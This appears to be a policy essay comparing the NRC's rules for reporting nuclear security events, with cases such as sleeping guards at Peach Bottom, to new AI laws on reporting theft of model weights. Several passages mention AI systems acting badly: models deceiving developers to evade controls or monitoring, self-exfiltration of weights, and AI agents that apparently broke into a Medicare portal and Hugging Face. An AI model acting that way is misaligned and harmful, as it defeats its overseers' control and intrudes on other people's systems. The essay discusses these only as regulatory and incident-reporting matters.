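Exelon's two investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards, none of them from the team that later appeared in the video. They focused on the towers because the NRC's summary mentioned them, and never visited the ready room. On 30 May Exelon replied that it could not confirm the allegations and listed its precautions, including random observations of guards in the towers. NRC staff believed that nobody could approach a tower without alerting the guard inside, but did not ask Exelon how it made these observations. After one phone call to Exelon about the radio checks, NRC staff closed the file on 22 August.

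On 10 September a reporter from the New York television station WCBS phoned the regional office and said he had a video of inattentive guards at Peach Bottom, but he would not give details. The office met the same day and decided this was potentially a significant safety issue. When staff watched the video on 20 September, they saw ten guards from one team, filmed in the ready room on four occasions between March and August. The room was locked, so supervisors could not make surprise checks, and a filing cabinet blocked the view from outside.

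The deadline for calling the NRC runs from discovery, so it may never start if guards keep quiet and the people responsible for calling don't find out. The former manager had alleged that Exelon's managers knew guards were sleeping. If they did, they may have had something to report much earlier. But the NRC's investigators declined to pursue that claim in the spring because the letter gave too little detail, according to the NRC's *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008).

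The Inspector General and the NRC's review team disagreed about how badly the agency had done. The Inspector General found that staff had treated two similar warnings inconsistently, had hardly tested Exelon's answer and, against the NRC's directive, had sent Exelon two complaints about Exelon's management. The NRC team was less critical. It concluded that staff had followed the process for two of the three concerns in the letter, and it doubted that asking for more information would have exposed the problem before September.

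The milder view has some support, because even after the video came out, guards told NRC inspectors that they knew nothing about inattentive colleagues. But the former manager had predicted that interviews would fail and had named the kind of room where a camera would catch inattentive guards. He told the Inspector General that he could also have named guards willing to confirm the story, if the NRC had contacted him despite his request that it not do so.

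Staff had also looked mainly at Peach Bottom's own history. In 2006 the NRC had investigated guards at the Turkey Point plant in Florida, who also worked for Wackenhut, and found them "wilfully inattentive to duty" (World Nuclear News, *NRC responds to plant security violations*). On the day the regional office watched the video, an official in the NRC's security office wrote in an internal e-mail that there were enough other cases of inattentive guards to justify a notice to the whole industry. A week later, the NRC sent every reactor licensee an advisory (NRC, 2007). The NRC wants reports from every site so that it can spot patterns. It already had much of the evidence for this one, but the people judging the letter don't seem to have used it.

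### The penalty, and whether it deterred anyone

In January 2009 the NRC proposed fining Exelon $65,000 after NRC investigators concluded that several guards had been deliberately inattentive and that several others had deliberately failed to tell their supervisors. According to the NRC's *Current Issues and Actions*, this broke a rule that armed responders must stay in contact with the alarm stations and be available immediately, and a licence condition about reporting aberrant behaviour. The proposed fine covered the guards' failure to report to their supervisors, but the NRC did not cite Exelon for failing to telephone it under § 73.71.

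The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group that had passed the former manager's letter to the Inspector General, thought the fine was far too small. *Peter Stockton's Comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference Seminar* called it "no deterrent at all" for Exelon, which made $2.7 billion in 2008, or the amount of the fine about every 13 minutes. Stockton calculated that the NRC could have fined Exelon up to $23 million by charging the maximum of $130,000 a day from March to September.

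That figure assumes a violation on every one of about 177 days, but the video showed four occasions. Four days at the maximum rate would come to $520,000, still eight times what the NRC proposed. The agency gave Exelon credit for acting promptly once the violations came to light. Exelon had replaced Wackenhut's guards with its own staff at all ten of its nuclear plants, and losing that work probably hurt Wackenhut far more than the fine hurt Exelon. A contractor that could lose that much work has strong reasons both to prevent guards from sleeping on duty and to keep quiet when they do.

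### When the licensee does not call

Turkey Point gives a more direct example of a missing report. In about August 2005, a shift lieutenant who worked for the security contractor removed and broke the firing pin of a weapon that guards were supposed to use if the plant was attacked. The NRC treated this as tampering, which required a call within an hour under the old Appendix G. The plant's owner, Florida Power & Light, did not make one. NRC investigators opened a case in February 2006, and the agency preliminarily concluded that one man had deliberately failed to make the report.

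In January 2008 the NRC proposed a single fine of $208,000 for four violations, more than three times the fine for Peach Bottom. Two violations were for armed responders without a proper weapon, in 2004 and 2005, one was for giving the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information, and one was for the missing call, so an outsider can't tell how much the missing call added to the fine. According to the NRC's letter, the company had argued that the tampering was not serious enough for this level of enforcement. World Nuclear News' *US regulator dishes out fines* reported that two workers who had removed firing pins were banned from NRC-related work for five years.

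The old list described this kind of tampering as an interruption of a reactor's *normal operation*, which a broken firing pin doesn't cause. The NRC relied on the same paragraph's mention of the security system. A supervisor could have honestly misread the paragraph, though the agency evidently didn't think that had happened here. Under the present rule, the licensee would have to ask whether the damage could stop the guards from protecting a target set. If it could, the licensee would have four hours to call.

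In another case, EA 96-458, the NRC cited a plant for letting unauthorised people into protected and vital areas and then failing to report an unauthorised entry within an hour. The failure to report was one of several violations, as at Turkey Point. This is probably typical, because the NRC can punish a licensee for not reporting an event only after it learns of the event some other way, such as through an inspection or a tip. Enforcement cases therefore can't show how many unreported events nobody found.

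Sometimes poor records keep a licensee from discovering that material is missing. In November 2007 the NRC cited Exelon's Dresden plant in Illinois for failures in its accounting for nuclear material from 1959 to 2007. The plant had not kept complete records or carried out proper yearly inventories, and it could not account for two fuel pellets and some detectors that contained nuclear material. The accounting rule requires a licensee to report missing material within an hour of discovery, but for decades Dresden could not reliably tell from its records whether anything was missing.

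### Too many calls

The one-hour rule also produced calls that the NRC did not want. In *Reporting of Safeguards Events (Generic Letter 91-03)* (1991), sent when the 1987 rule was less than four years old, the agency told reactor operators and sites with large amounts of weapons-usable material that they no longer had to report certain security events promptly. It said the unnecessary calls burdened licensees and affected its Operations Center.

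A licensee that was unsure whether to call had only an hour to decide, and the NRC could fine it for staying silent but not for calling needlessly. Each call also required a detailed written report, at first within 30 days. The rule could therefore bring in too many trivial reports from nervous sites and miss some serious events at less careful sites, which might avoid both the call and the paperwork. Twenty years after the letter, the NRC was complaining that some licensees were reluctant to report.

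In January 1999, NRC staff proposed a more thorough change that would allow eight hours for the call and 60 days for the written report. The agency finished the rule in 2003, after the attacks of September 2001. It granted the 60 days but kept the one-hour call because, according to the Federal Register notice, it might need to warn other licensees and federal agencies quickly. The NRC expected the extra month to give licensees time to finish their analysis, so that they would send fewer corrections, and estimated an average saving of six hours per response. It did not extend the deadlines for less urgent calls until the 2023 rule.

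The industry's complaint then shifted from the deadlines to the wording. The Nuclear Energy Institute objected that the draft rule and guide used words such as "could", "may" and "is likely to", which would force licensees to make subjective judgments and might cause "excessive and unnecessary reporting". The NRC disagreed, saying that such words in its guidance allowed for differences of degree and gave licensees some flexibility.

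The industry had a point about over-reporting, because the test for weakened security is whether a failure *could* allow unauthorised or undetected access, and a worried supervisor can imagine a way past almost any broken lock. But if licensees had to report only failures that were *likely* to let somebody in, they would rarely report a dead alarm zone, since intruders are rare. The NRC's better answer was to let licensees record a failure instead of reporting it if they had compensated for it in time.

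The NRC's list of *Generic Letters* marks the 1991 letter with a "W", apparently for withdrawn, and cites the notice of the 2023 rule. The argument continued after the new rule came out, with licensees seeking exemptions and complaining at an NRC public meeting on 31 July 2025.

Over-reporting is easier to notice than under-reporting, because somebody has to answer each call. But the number of calls alone doesn't show that licensees report too much. The NRC would learn more from the share of reports that licensees later withdraw and their reasons for withdrawing them. If most withdrawn reports concerned the same kind of event, the rule or the guide would probably need clearer wording about such events. A moderate number of withdrawals is healthy, since the NRC wants licensees to call before they are certain.

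### What event counts leave out

The NRC has also published collections of security events. The edition of its *Safeguards Summary Event List* that runs through 1990 briefly describes several hundred, mostly from official reporting channels. Its categories include bomb-related events, intrusions, missing or allegedly stolen material, tampering and vandalism, arson, firearms and sabotage.

A count of each type would show roughly what the NRC was hearing about. If tampering entries doubled in a year, somebody could read them and look for a common cause. The counts are much less useful for estimating how often nuclear sites face each kind of threat.

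The types combine very different events, so material missing because of a clerical error goes in the same group as material that someone may have stolen. The reporting rules also determine which events reach the list. Under the 1987 rule, a site could often record a failed entry by someone of unknown purpose in its own log instead of calling the NRC. A count of intrusions based on those calls would leave out many failed attempts, although they are useful evidence about who is trying to get in.

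Changes in the rules can also look like changes in behaviour. The list has a group for alcohol and drug cases among reactor operators, guards and managers, but only for the years before 1990. Anyone who relied on the counts alone would conclude that these cases stopped that year. The generic letter that cut the number of prompt reports came out in March 1991, just over two months after this edition ends. If later editions had fewer events of some types, the letter could be the reason.

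The NRC's cost estimates for the 2023 rule have a similar weakness, because they cover only what the rule added. The agency estimated the extra paperwork for a typical year and valued it at $288 an hour. The table gives the NRC's figures for responses and hours. The costs in the first two rows are those hours multiplied by that rate.

| Part of the 2023 rule | Added responses a year | Added hours a year | Cost |
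| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firearms provisions | 2,146 | 3,772 | $1,086,336 |
| Security event and suspicious activity reports | 154 | 1,807 | $520,416 |
| Total | 2,300 | 5,579 | $1,606,752 |

The reporting changes therefore account for about a third of the added cost but only 7 per cent of the added responses. Each of these responses takes nearly 12 hours on average, though some of that time may go on preparation. The suspicious activity rule alone applies to 125 sites, so the NRC expected little more than one extra response per site per year.

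These figures exclude calls that licensees already had to make. The NRC treated all four-hour events at facilities as an existing requirement that added no new burden. But those events include attempted entry, which licensees had often only logged under the old rule. The estimate therefore probably leaves out some new calls, though the number may be small because attempted entries are rare.

The NRC needs the written reports to learn why events happen, which counts and cost estimates don't show. The reports let its staff look for problems common to several sites, as the NRC explained in the 2003 notice in the Federal Register. Under the June 2026 proposal, it would no longer get written reports for eight-hour events.

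The NRC may also have fewer people to compare reports. The 2003 rule required licensees to send a copy of each written security report to a division of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. The agency recently eliminated that office, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). Other staff may have taken over the work, but a reorganisation is a good time to check that someone still reads the reports.

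### What the public cannot see

Outsiders have less information than the NRC for judging how well the system works. The NRC explains that telephone notifications, written reports and a licensee's own records may all contain Safeguards Information or classified information, and federal law prohibits it from publishing either. The same is true of security plans, so someone who learns that a guard took 14 minutes to reach a broken alarm can't check the plan to see whether he was late.

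The NRC also withholds some of its enforcement decisions. The *OE Annual Report* for 2009, from the NRC's Office of Enforcement, counts 126 of the more serious enforcement actions that year, including 17 proposed fines that totalled $174,000. The fine for Peach Bottom, which the NRC announced, was presumably more than a third of that amount. The report includes non-public security cases in its totals but does not describe them. The public can't find out which plants were involved in these cases, what went wrong or whether the plants have fixed it.

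The case for secrecy is strong while a weakness still exists. A report might reveal how long an alarm has been out and when the repair is due. Even after the repair, the report can help an attacker by showing how quickly guards respond and what kind of equipment fails. An attacker could also piece together a plan from several reports that each seem harmless.

But the NRC can accept that argument without keeping everything secret indefinitely. The public documents on Peach Bottom show that supervisors had to visit each fixed post at least twice per 12-hour shift, that guards woke each other for radio checks and that nobody could see into the ready room. Those details would have helped an attacker in August 2007, but they were much less useful once Exelon had put supervisors on duty round the clock, as the NRC announced, and was replacing the guard force.

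Critics argue that publicity makes both licensees and the NRC behave better. Stockton wanted penalties to deter through bad publicity as well as money, and for a company of Exelon's size, publicity was surely the greater threat. The NRC's conduct supports his argument. In March, it received a letter describing how guards covered for each other, and a month later it referred the matter to the licensee. In September, a reporter who offered hardly any detail got a meeting the same day. Staff may have taken the second warning more seriously because there was a video, rather than because it might appear on television, but the former manager had told them in March how to get similar footage themselves.

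Secrecy also contributed to the failed investigation. The NRC wanted to protect the former manager's identity, so it paraphrased his concerns and never spoke to him. One of Exelon's investigators told the Inspector General that the company might have approached its review differently if it had known more. The NRC could have passed on the detail about the radio checks without naming anyone, although Exelon might have guessed that it came from someone who knew the guards well.

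The dispute over the June 2026 proposal shows why outsiders want better information. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group that has long pressed for stronger nuclear security, objects mainly to the proposed defences. It says the changes would let plants dismiss their armed response forces and rely on local police, who may arrive late because they have other emergencies to deal with. Edwin Lyman, its director of nuclear power safety, says the aim is simply to save reactor owners money. (The group does welcome the proposal's stricter protection for certain more highly enriched reactor fuels, which it considers a target for terrorists who want a nuclear weapon.)

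Records of how quickly police have reached nuclear sites would help to settle whether Lyman is right about the delays, but they would also help an attacker. The NRC could wait a few years and then publish national figures that don't name any plant. The old event list is a precedent for releasing at least short summaries. National figures would show whether police are usually fast enough, but people who live near a particular plant would still have to trust the NRC about how quickly police would reach that plant.

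## What AI laws require when model weights are targeted

The NRC and its licensees have had decades to debate which failed attempts and broken alarms should be reported. AI developers are only beginning to face reporting duties. California already requires them to report some incidents involving model weights. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, Illinois has passed a similar law, and the European Union's AI Act includes a reporting duty. The White House is reviewing a federal rule on cyber incidents of every kind, which would probably cover the largest developers.

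These laws differ most in whether a developer must report a theft of weights that has not hurt anybody. The state laws generally require a report only if the theft has caused harm.

### California counts a theft once somebody is hurt

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must report each *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

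The Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or *exfiltration* (copying them out of the systems meant to hold them), but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This wording appears in both the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and an analysis by a California Assembly committee.

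Suppose somebody copies a model's weights in January and the developer finds out the next day. If the theft hasn't injured anyone, SB 53 doesn't require a report. Then in September, criminals use the copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft has now resulted in a death, and the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering that connection.

A developer may never discover that its stolen model has caused harm. When customers use a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can look at records of what they did. It has no such records when a thief runs the model on other machines, and a hospital attacked with malicious code may have no way to tell which model wrote it. So the developer might not report the theft even after somebody has died from it.

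The injury condition works better for modified weights. If an intruder alters the weights on the developer's servers and the model then gives a customer dangerous advice, the developer still has the records and can probably connect the two events.

SB 53 also gives a developer 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A theft of weights isn't a critical safety incident until it has injured somebody. Read literally, the provision doesn't require the developer to report the theft before then, even if it knows that a terrorist group has the weights and what the group plans to do. The developer would surely call the police anyway, and a court might read the provision more generously. A nuclear licensee, by contrast, has to call even about a threat of theft.

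Two other kinds of critical safety incident don't require an injury:

- Harm from a *catastrophic risk* that has come about. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
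- Deception by the model itself. The developer must report if a model deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A stolen model that carried out a ruinous cyberattack by itself could meet the first description even if nobody was injured. The theft alone wouldn't meet it, however much it cost the developer, because the description covers only certain acts by a model, and copying the file is something a person does.

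The second description is closer to the nuclear rules on weakened security, since it covers the failure of a control even if nothing else goes wrong. But whether it applies depends on who defeated the control. The developer may have to report the failure if a model tricks its way past the system that restricts access to its weights, but not if an engineer turns off the same system by mistake or for a bribe, even though the weights are just as exposed.

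The fourth kind, loss of control of a model, again requires a death or bodily injury.

The injury condition fits badly with the Act's own finding that reporting should keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A stolen copy of a model that can help someone build a weapon is an emerging risk from the day of the theft. Without the condition, companies would probably still have to report few trivial thefts, because the 10²⁶ threshold already limits the law to a small number of very capable models. This weakens the best defence of the condition, which is that SB 53 is a law about catastrophes and most thefts of company files threaten only the owner's profits.

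From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The requirement doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident", so the state may not revisit it soon.

### New York dropped a broader trigger

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much closer to the nuclear approach. According to the National Law Review, the version first signed gave developers 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to the state's homeland security and emergency services division. Examples of such incidents included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape of model weights" and critical failures of technical controls.

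The incident only had to provide "demonstrable evidence of increased risk of critical harm", so it could count even if nobody was hurt. People would have argued over that phrase, much as they have over "could allow unauthorised access" at nuclear plants, but the theft of a dangerous model's weights would very likely have met the standard. Attempted theft wasn't among the examples, but they were only examples, so a serious attempt that exposed a weakness in the defences might also have counted.

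New York then amended the Act before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the new definition of a critical safety incident begins with the same words about weights as California's. The definition then requires that access to the weights result in death or injury, according to the entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

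New York kept its shorter deadline of 72 hours. According to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 24-hour duty for imminent danger is the same as California's.

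"Reasonable belief" is a better standard than California's "discovering" when a developer isn't sure what an intruder took. It resembles the "reason to believe" standard in the nuclear rule on attempted theft. However, the developer must believe both that someone got to the weights and that someone has died or been injured, so the 72-hour deadline could start months after the theft, when it would do little good.

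Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists "certain unauthorized access to frontier-model weights" among the incidents it covers. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions as nearly identical, so "certain" presumably refers to the injury condition. Developers must report to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

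Legal summaries differ on when this duty starts. Carahsoft gives 1 January 2027 for incident reports, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 for the core duties, including these reports. A developer would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

Illinois also requires large developers to get an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and looks at its internal controls. The state gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of the developer receiving the audit. An auditor might notice that somebody had turned off an access control for three weeks, as an NRC inspector might when reading a plant's log. But the auditor might not notice until a year later, and the state would learn about it only if the auditor thought it worth including.

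### The European code covers theft without injury

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable models on the EU market. They must report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the European AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

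Theft probably does not count as a serious incident under the Act, which defines these incidents by their results, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Recital 115, an introductory passage that helps interpret the Act, refers to a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model". Somebody who steals a model is not developing it, and may not use it for months.

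The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, is clearer. Its chapter on safety and security appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 9.3, signatories have five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", even if no one is injured. The glossary defines exfiltration to include access to the weights as well as their transfer out of secure storage, whether by the model itself or by an "unauthorised actor".

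The reporting deadline applies if "the involvement of their model" led to the breach, directly or indirectly. A model that copies itself to an outside server is plainly involved. But if a person steals the weights, a provider that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the model was only what was stolen and did not lead to the breach.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the glossary, which would have no reason to mention an unauthorised actor if only models could exfiltrate weights. The Code also asks signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose, and it treats model theft as a source of systemic risk, so it probably covers theft by people. But the Code says that the Act's definitions prevail over its own, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents as a question the Code leaves open. A signatory that isn't sure whether a theft must be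 reported should report it, especially as the Code says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The process after that resembles the nuclear sequence of a call followed by a written report. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. The provider updates this report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then has 60 days to send a final report with the root cause. The duty applies throughout a model's life, including before release, which matters because a thief may well prefer an unreleased model.

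The Code also defines a *near miss* as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. An intruder stopped on the way to the weights seems a good example. Signatories don't have to report near misses separately, but the AI Office could hear about them in two ways.

After a successful theft, the provider's report must include any patterns from its monitoring that are connected to the theft, such as data on earlier near misses. Those data could show that the same group had already tried twice, but by then the group would have the weights.

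The other way is through the *Model Report*, in which the provider explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The provider must update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a near miss, has materially undermined the explanation. It must send the AI Office the updated version within five business days of approving it. The provider must also reassess its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages such risks, if its security measures become materially less effective.

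The AI Office may learn about attempts and weakened security through this update requirement, but not quickly or reliably. The provider only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". It also decides whether the event undermined its explanation, and it could easily regard a stopped intruder as proof that its security works.

### The federal cyber rule may cover theft too

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but companies don't have to follow it until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, then missed a legal deadline for the final version in October 2025 and a target in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House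 on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 11 November. The draft final rule isn't public, and Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the public doesn't know how far CISA has changed the proposal.

The proposed rule would apply to an event that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" an information system, or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it (National Law Review, 2026). The event must also be "substantial", for example because it involves a substantial loss of confidentiality. A company would have 72 hours to report the event to CISA after reasonably believing it had happened, and 24 hours to report any ransom payment.

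Copying a frontier model's weights would seem to be a substantial loss of confidentiality by almost any measure, so the company would have to report it even if the thieves never ran the model. This general cyber rule could therefore do more to get thefts reported than the state laws written specifically for AI.

It probably wouldn't cover attempts, because the word "actually" seems to exclude an event that could have compromised the system but didn't. If an intruder failed to reach the weights but stole a large amount of customer data on the way, the company would have to report the stolen data.

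The proposal might not cover AI developers. It covers organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology, if they are too large to count as small businesses, along with some smaller ones that meet special criteria. One security executive told Infosecurity Magazine that it covered about 316,000 organisations in total. A large AI company presumably belongs to the information technology sector, but Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* says it isn't clear how CISA will define covered organisations after complaints that the proposal was too broad.

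In the meantime, any organisation can report to CISA voluntarily. On 9 November 2026 the agency introduced a more detailed form that helps it link related attacks. "One organization's detection is another's protection," said CISA official Chris Butera. The NRC wants every nuclear site to call early for the same reason.

Some developers have other reporting duties because they are publicly traded or do defence work. Publicly traded developers must file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission within four days of deciding that a cyber incident is material to investors. Defence contractors with security clearance must report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours. A privately owned developer without such clearance would have neither duty, even if it lost equally dangerous weights.

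### What goes in the report, and who sees it

California, New York and Illinois require little information. The developer must give the date of the event, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same four items for Illinois.

Those items may be enough for a first notice, but they don't include the root cause, the repair or any earlier similar event, all of which a nuclear licensee must describe in its written report. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after filing its report "may" amend it, whereas a nuclear licensee must call again.

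The three states protect reports from disclosure to differing degrees. California and New York exempt reports of critical safety incidents from their public-records laws. Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026) says Illinois allows certain reports to be exempted. Article 78 of the EU AI Act protects the confidentiality of what providers send to the AI Office.

All three states will publish yearly summaries that combine incidents without naming developers, with California starting in 2027 and the others in 2028. But there are so few frontier developers that a line about one theft that led to injuries would probably let a journalist work out whose model it was. The California and New York laws let the state leave out anything that would compromise a developer's security, so the most interesting cases might not appear.

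In New York and Illinois, a developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. New York can impose these penalties only on *large* frontier developers, although smaller ones also have to report. California has civil penalties too. Under California's definition, a large frontier developer has revenue of more than $500 million a year, so a $1 million fine would be less than one day's revenue. Such a fine is far more than the $65,000 the NRC proposed for Peach Bottom, but a developer that feared losing customers over a stolen model might still expect to lose more money by reporting the theft than by paying the fine.

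CISA would enforce its rule with subpoenas and, if necessary, in court. In the EU, a provider that refuses to sign the Code still has to report, because the AI Act itself requires it and sets its own penalties.

### Three scenarios

To compare the laws, suppose that each of these things happens at a large American developer:

1. An intruder uses an employee's stolen password to enter the company's network. Security staff cut him off before he reaches the weights or anything else valuable.
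2. Somebody copies the complete weights of a frontier model. The company finds the transfer in its records the next day but doesn't know who did it or of any harm.
3. An engineer discovers that a control that limits who can read the weights has been switched off for three weeks. The company knows of no intruder.

The table assumes that the developer has signed the European Code, that all three state laws are in effect, and that CISA's final rule covers the developer and keeps the proposed trigger. It includes the original New York wording for comparison.

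| Law | Intruder stopped | Weights copied, no known harm | Control off for three weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | No report | No report unless death or injury results, then 15 days | No report, unless the model disabled the control by deception |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No report | No report unless death or injury results, then 72 hours | No report, with the same exception |
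| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | Probably no report | Report within 72 hours if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm | Possibly a report within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Illinois SB 315 | No report | Apparently no report unless death or injury results, then 72 hours | No report, with the same exception |
| EU Code of Practice | No incident report, but possibly an updated Model Report later | Report within five days | No incident report, but a reassessment and possibly an updated Model Report |
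| CIRCIA, as proposed | No report | Probably a report within 72 hours | No report |

At a nuclear site, the closest equivalents would require calls within four hours, one hour and eight hours respectively.

In the second scenario, the developer would have to tell the AI Office in Brussels about the theft within five days. None of the three state laws would require it to tell anyone in the United States, and that gap would remain until CISA's rule takes effect. The company would almost certainly call the FBI, but it would choose what to say and when, and it might wait if it was worried about its next round of funding.

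In the third scenario, "no known intruder" could mean that the company has checked complete records of every attempt to read the weights while the control was off, or that the records stopped when the control did. The company can be fairly confident that nobody copied the weights in the first case, but has no way to tell in the second. The laws would treat both cases alike, because missing records alone are hardly enough for a reasonable belief that someone stole the weights, so a developer that keeps worse records would have less to report.

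The nuclear rule avoids this by making the opening itself reportable, so a licensee can't escape the duty by having no evidence either way.

If the intruder in the first scenario had opened the folder with the weights before security staff stopped him, the European Code would probably require a report within five days, because it covers access as well as transfer. The American laws would probably still not require one, because nobody was hurt and he took nothing.

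### What developers and the White House can add voluntarily

Under SB 53, a developer can bind itself to do more than the law otherwise requires. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer and how it responds to critical safety incidents. If it committed in the framework to telling the government about every serious attempt to steal its weights, it would break the law by failing to report one. New York's Attorney General can also seek penalties from a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework.

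Such a promise would have weaknesses. The developer writes it, so it can decide what counts as serious. It can also remove the promise later, as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that promises to disclose attempts may also look less secure than a competitor that promises nothing, even if both face the same number of attempts.

In the third scenario, leaving the access control off for three weeks probably violates SB 53 if the developer promised in its framework to keep it on. The Act doesn't require the developer to report the lapse, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is following the framework, such as knowingly telling the public that it had kept its promise. Employees can report problems under the state's whistleblower law, which may be the most likely way for California to learn of such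 a lapse. The Peach Bottom warning also came from a former insider.

The White House has not filled the gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the administration's AI framework, which it planned to keep private, had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by advanced models before their release. The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to report a theft or attempted theft.

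### Events that these laws don't reach

None of these laws sets a deadline for reporting:

- a failed attempt to steal weights;
- a threat to steal them, or a warning that somebody plans to;
- suspicious activity, such as a stranger asking engineers where the company stores its weights;
- a failed or disabled security control that nobody is known to have used;
- a newly found flaw that could defeat the company's whole defence.

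A nuclear licensee with the corresponding duties would have to report each of these by phone, except a failed control that it had compensated for in time. The European Code comes closest to covering them, through its provisions on near misses and Model Report updates. The original New York Act might also have covered some of them.

The European chapter was written on the assumption that between 5 and 15 providers would have to follow its rules, compared with the 138 nuclear sites that have to call the NRC. A duty to report attempts would therefore affect few companies, though each might face far more attempts than a nuclear plant does. A thief could also try to break into most of the world's leading developers within a few weeks. Each developer would see one failed intrusion, and nobody would see the pattern unless the developers chose to share what they knew.

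If Congress passed a stricter reporting duty, developers would not necessarily have to report separately under state law. California and New York can each accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent and is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk from AI. CISA's rule may not qualify, because it is meant to deal with cyber incidents in general. A federal rule on stolen and targeted weights could qualify. If both states accepted it, a developer would make one report to the federal government and send New York a copy.

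## Intrusions at AI developers and how they came to be known

AI developers face few legal deadlines for disclosing intrusions, so they have mostly decided for themselves when to tell anyone. In the five cases below, the public found out between five days and almost two years after the intrusion or theft began.

| Case | When it happened | When a company discovered it | When an authority heard | When the public learned |
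| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hacker enters OpenAI's staff forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Never, according to press reports in July 2024 | 4 July 2024 |
| An engineer takes Google's AI secrets | 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | December 2023 | Apparently between 29 December 2023 and 6 March 2024 | 6 March 2024 |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
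| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for who was behind it |
| Someone hides a recorder in an OpenAI meeting room | About 28 September 2026 | 30 September | By 8 October | 13 October |

None of these incidents is a known theft of model weights. In the Medicare and Hugging Face cases, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) got into other organisations' systems. Both cases show how long it can take to report an intrusion.

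### Copying a model, imitating it and using it without permission

A thief who copies the weights has the model itself and can pass it to other people or retrain it to remove its safety limits.

Someone can also imitate a model without touching its weights, by sending it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This method, called *distillation*, produces only an approximation of the original. The questions also leave records on the developer's servers, so the developer may notice and close the accounts involved. The developer may lose a lot of business to the imitation, but distillation doesn't mean that anyone got past the controls on the weights. The nuclear rules have no equivalent, because no one can obtain a plant's plutonium through ordinary use of its services.

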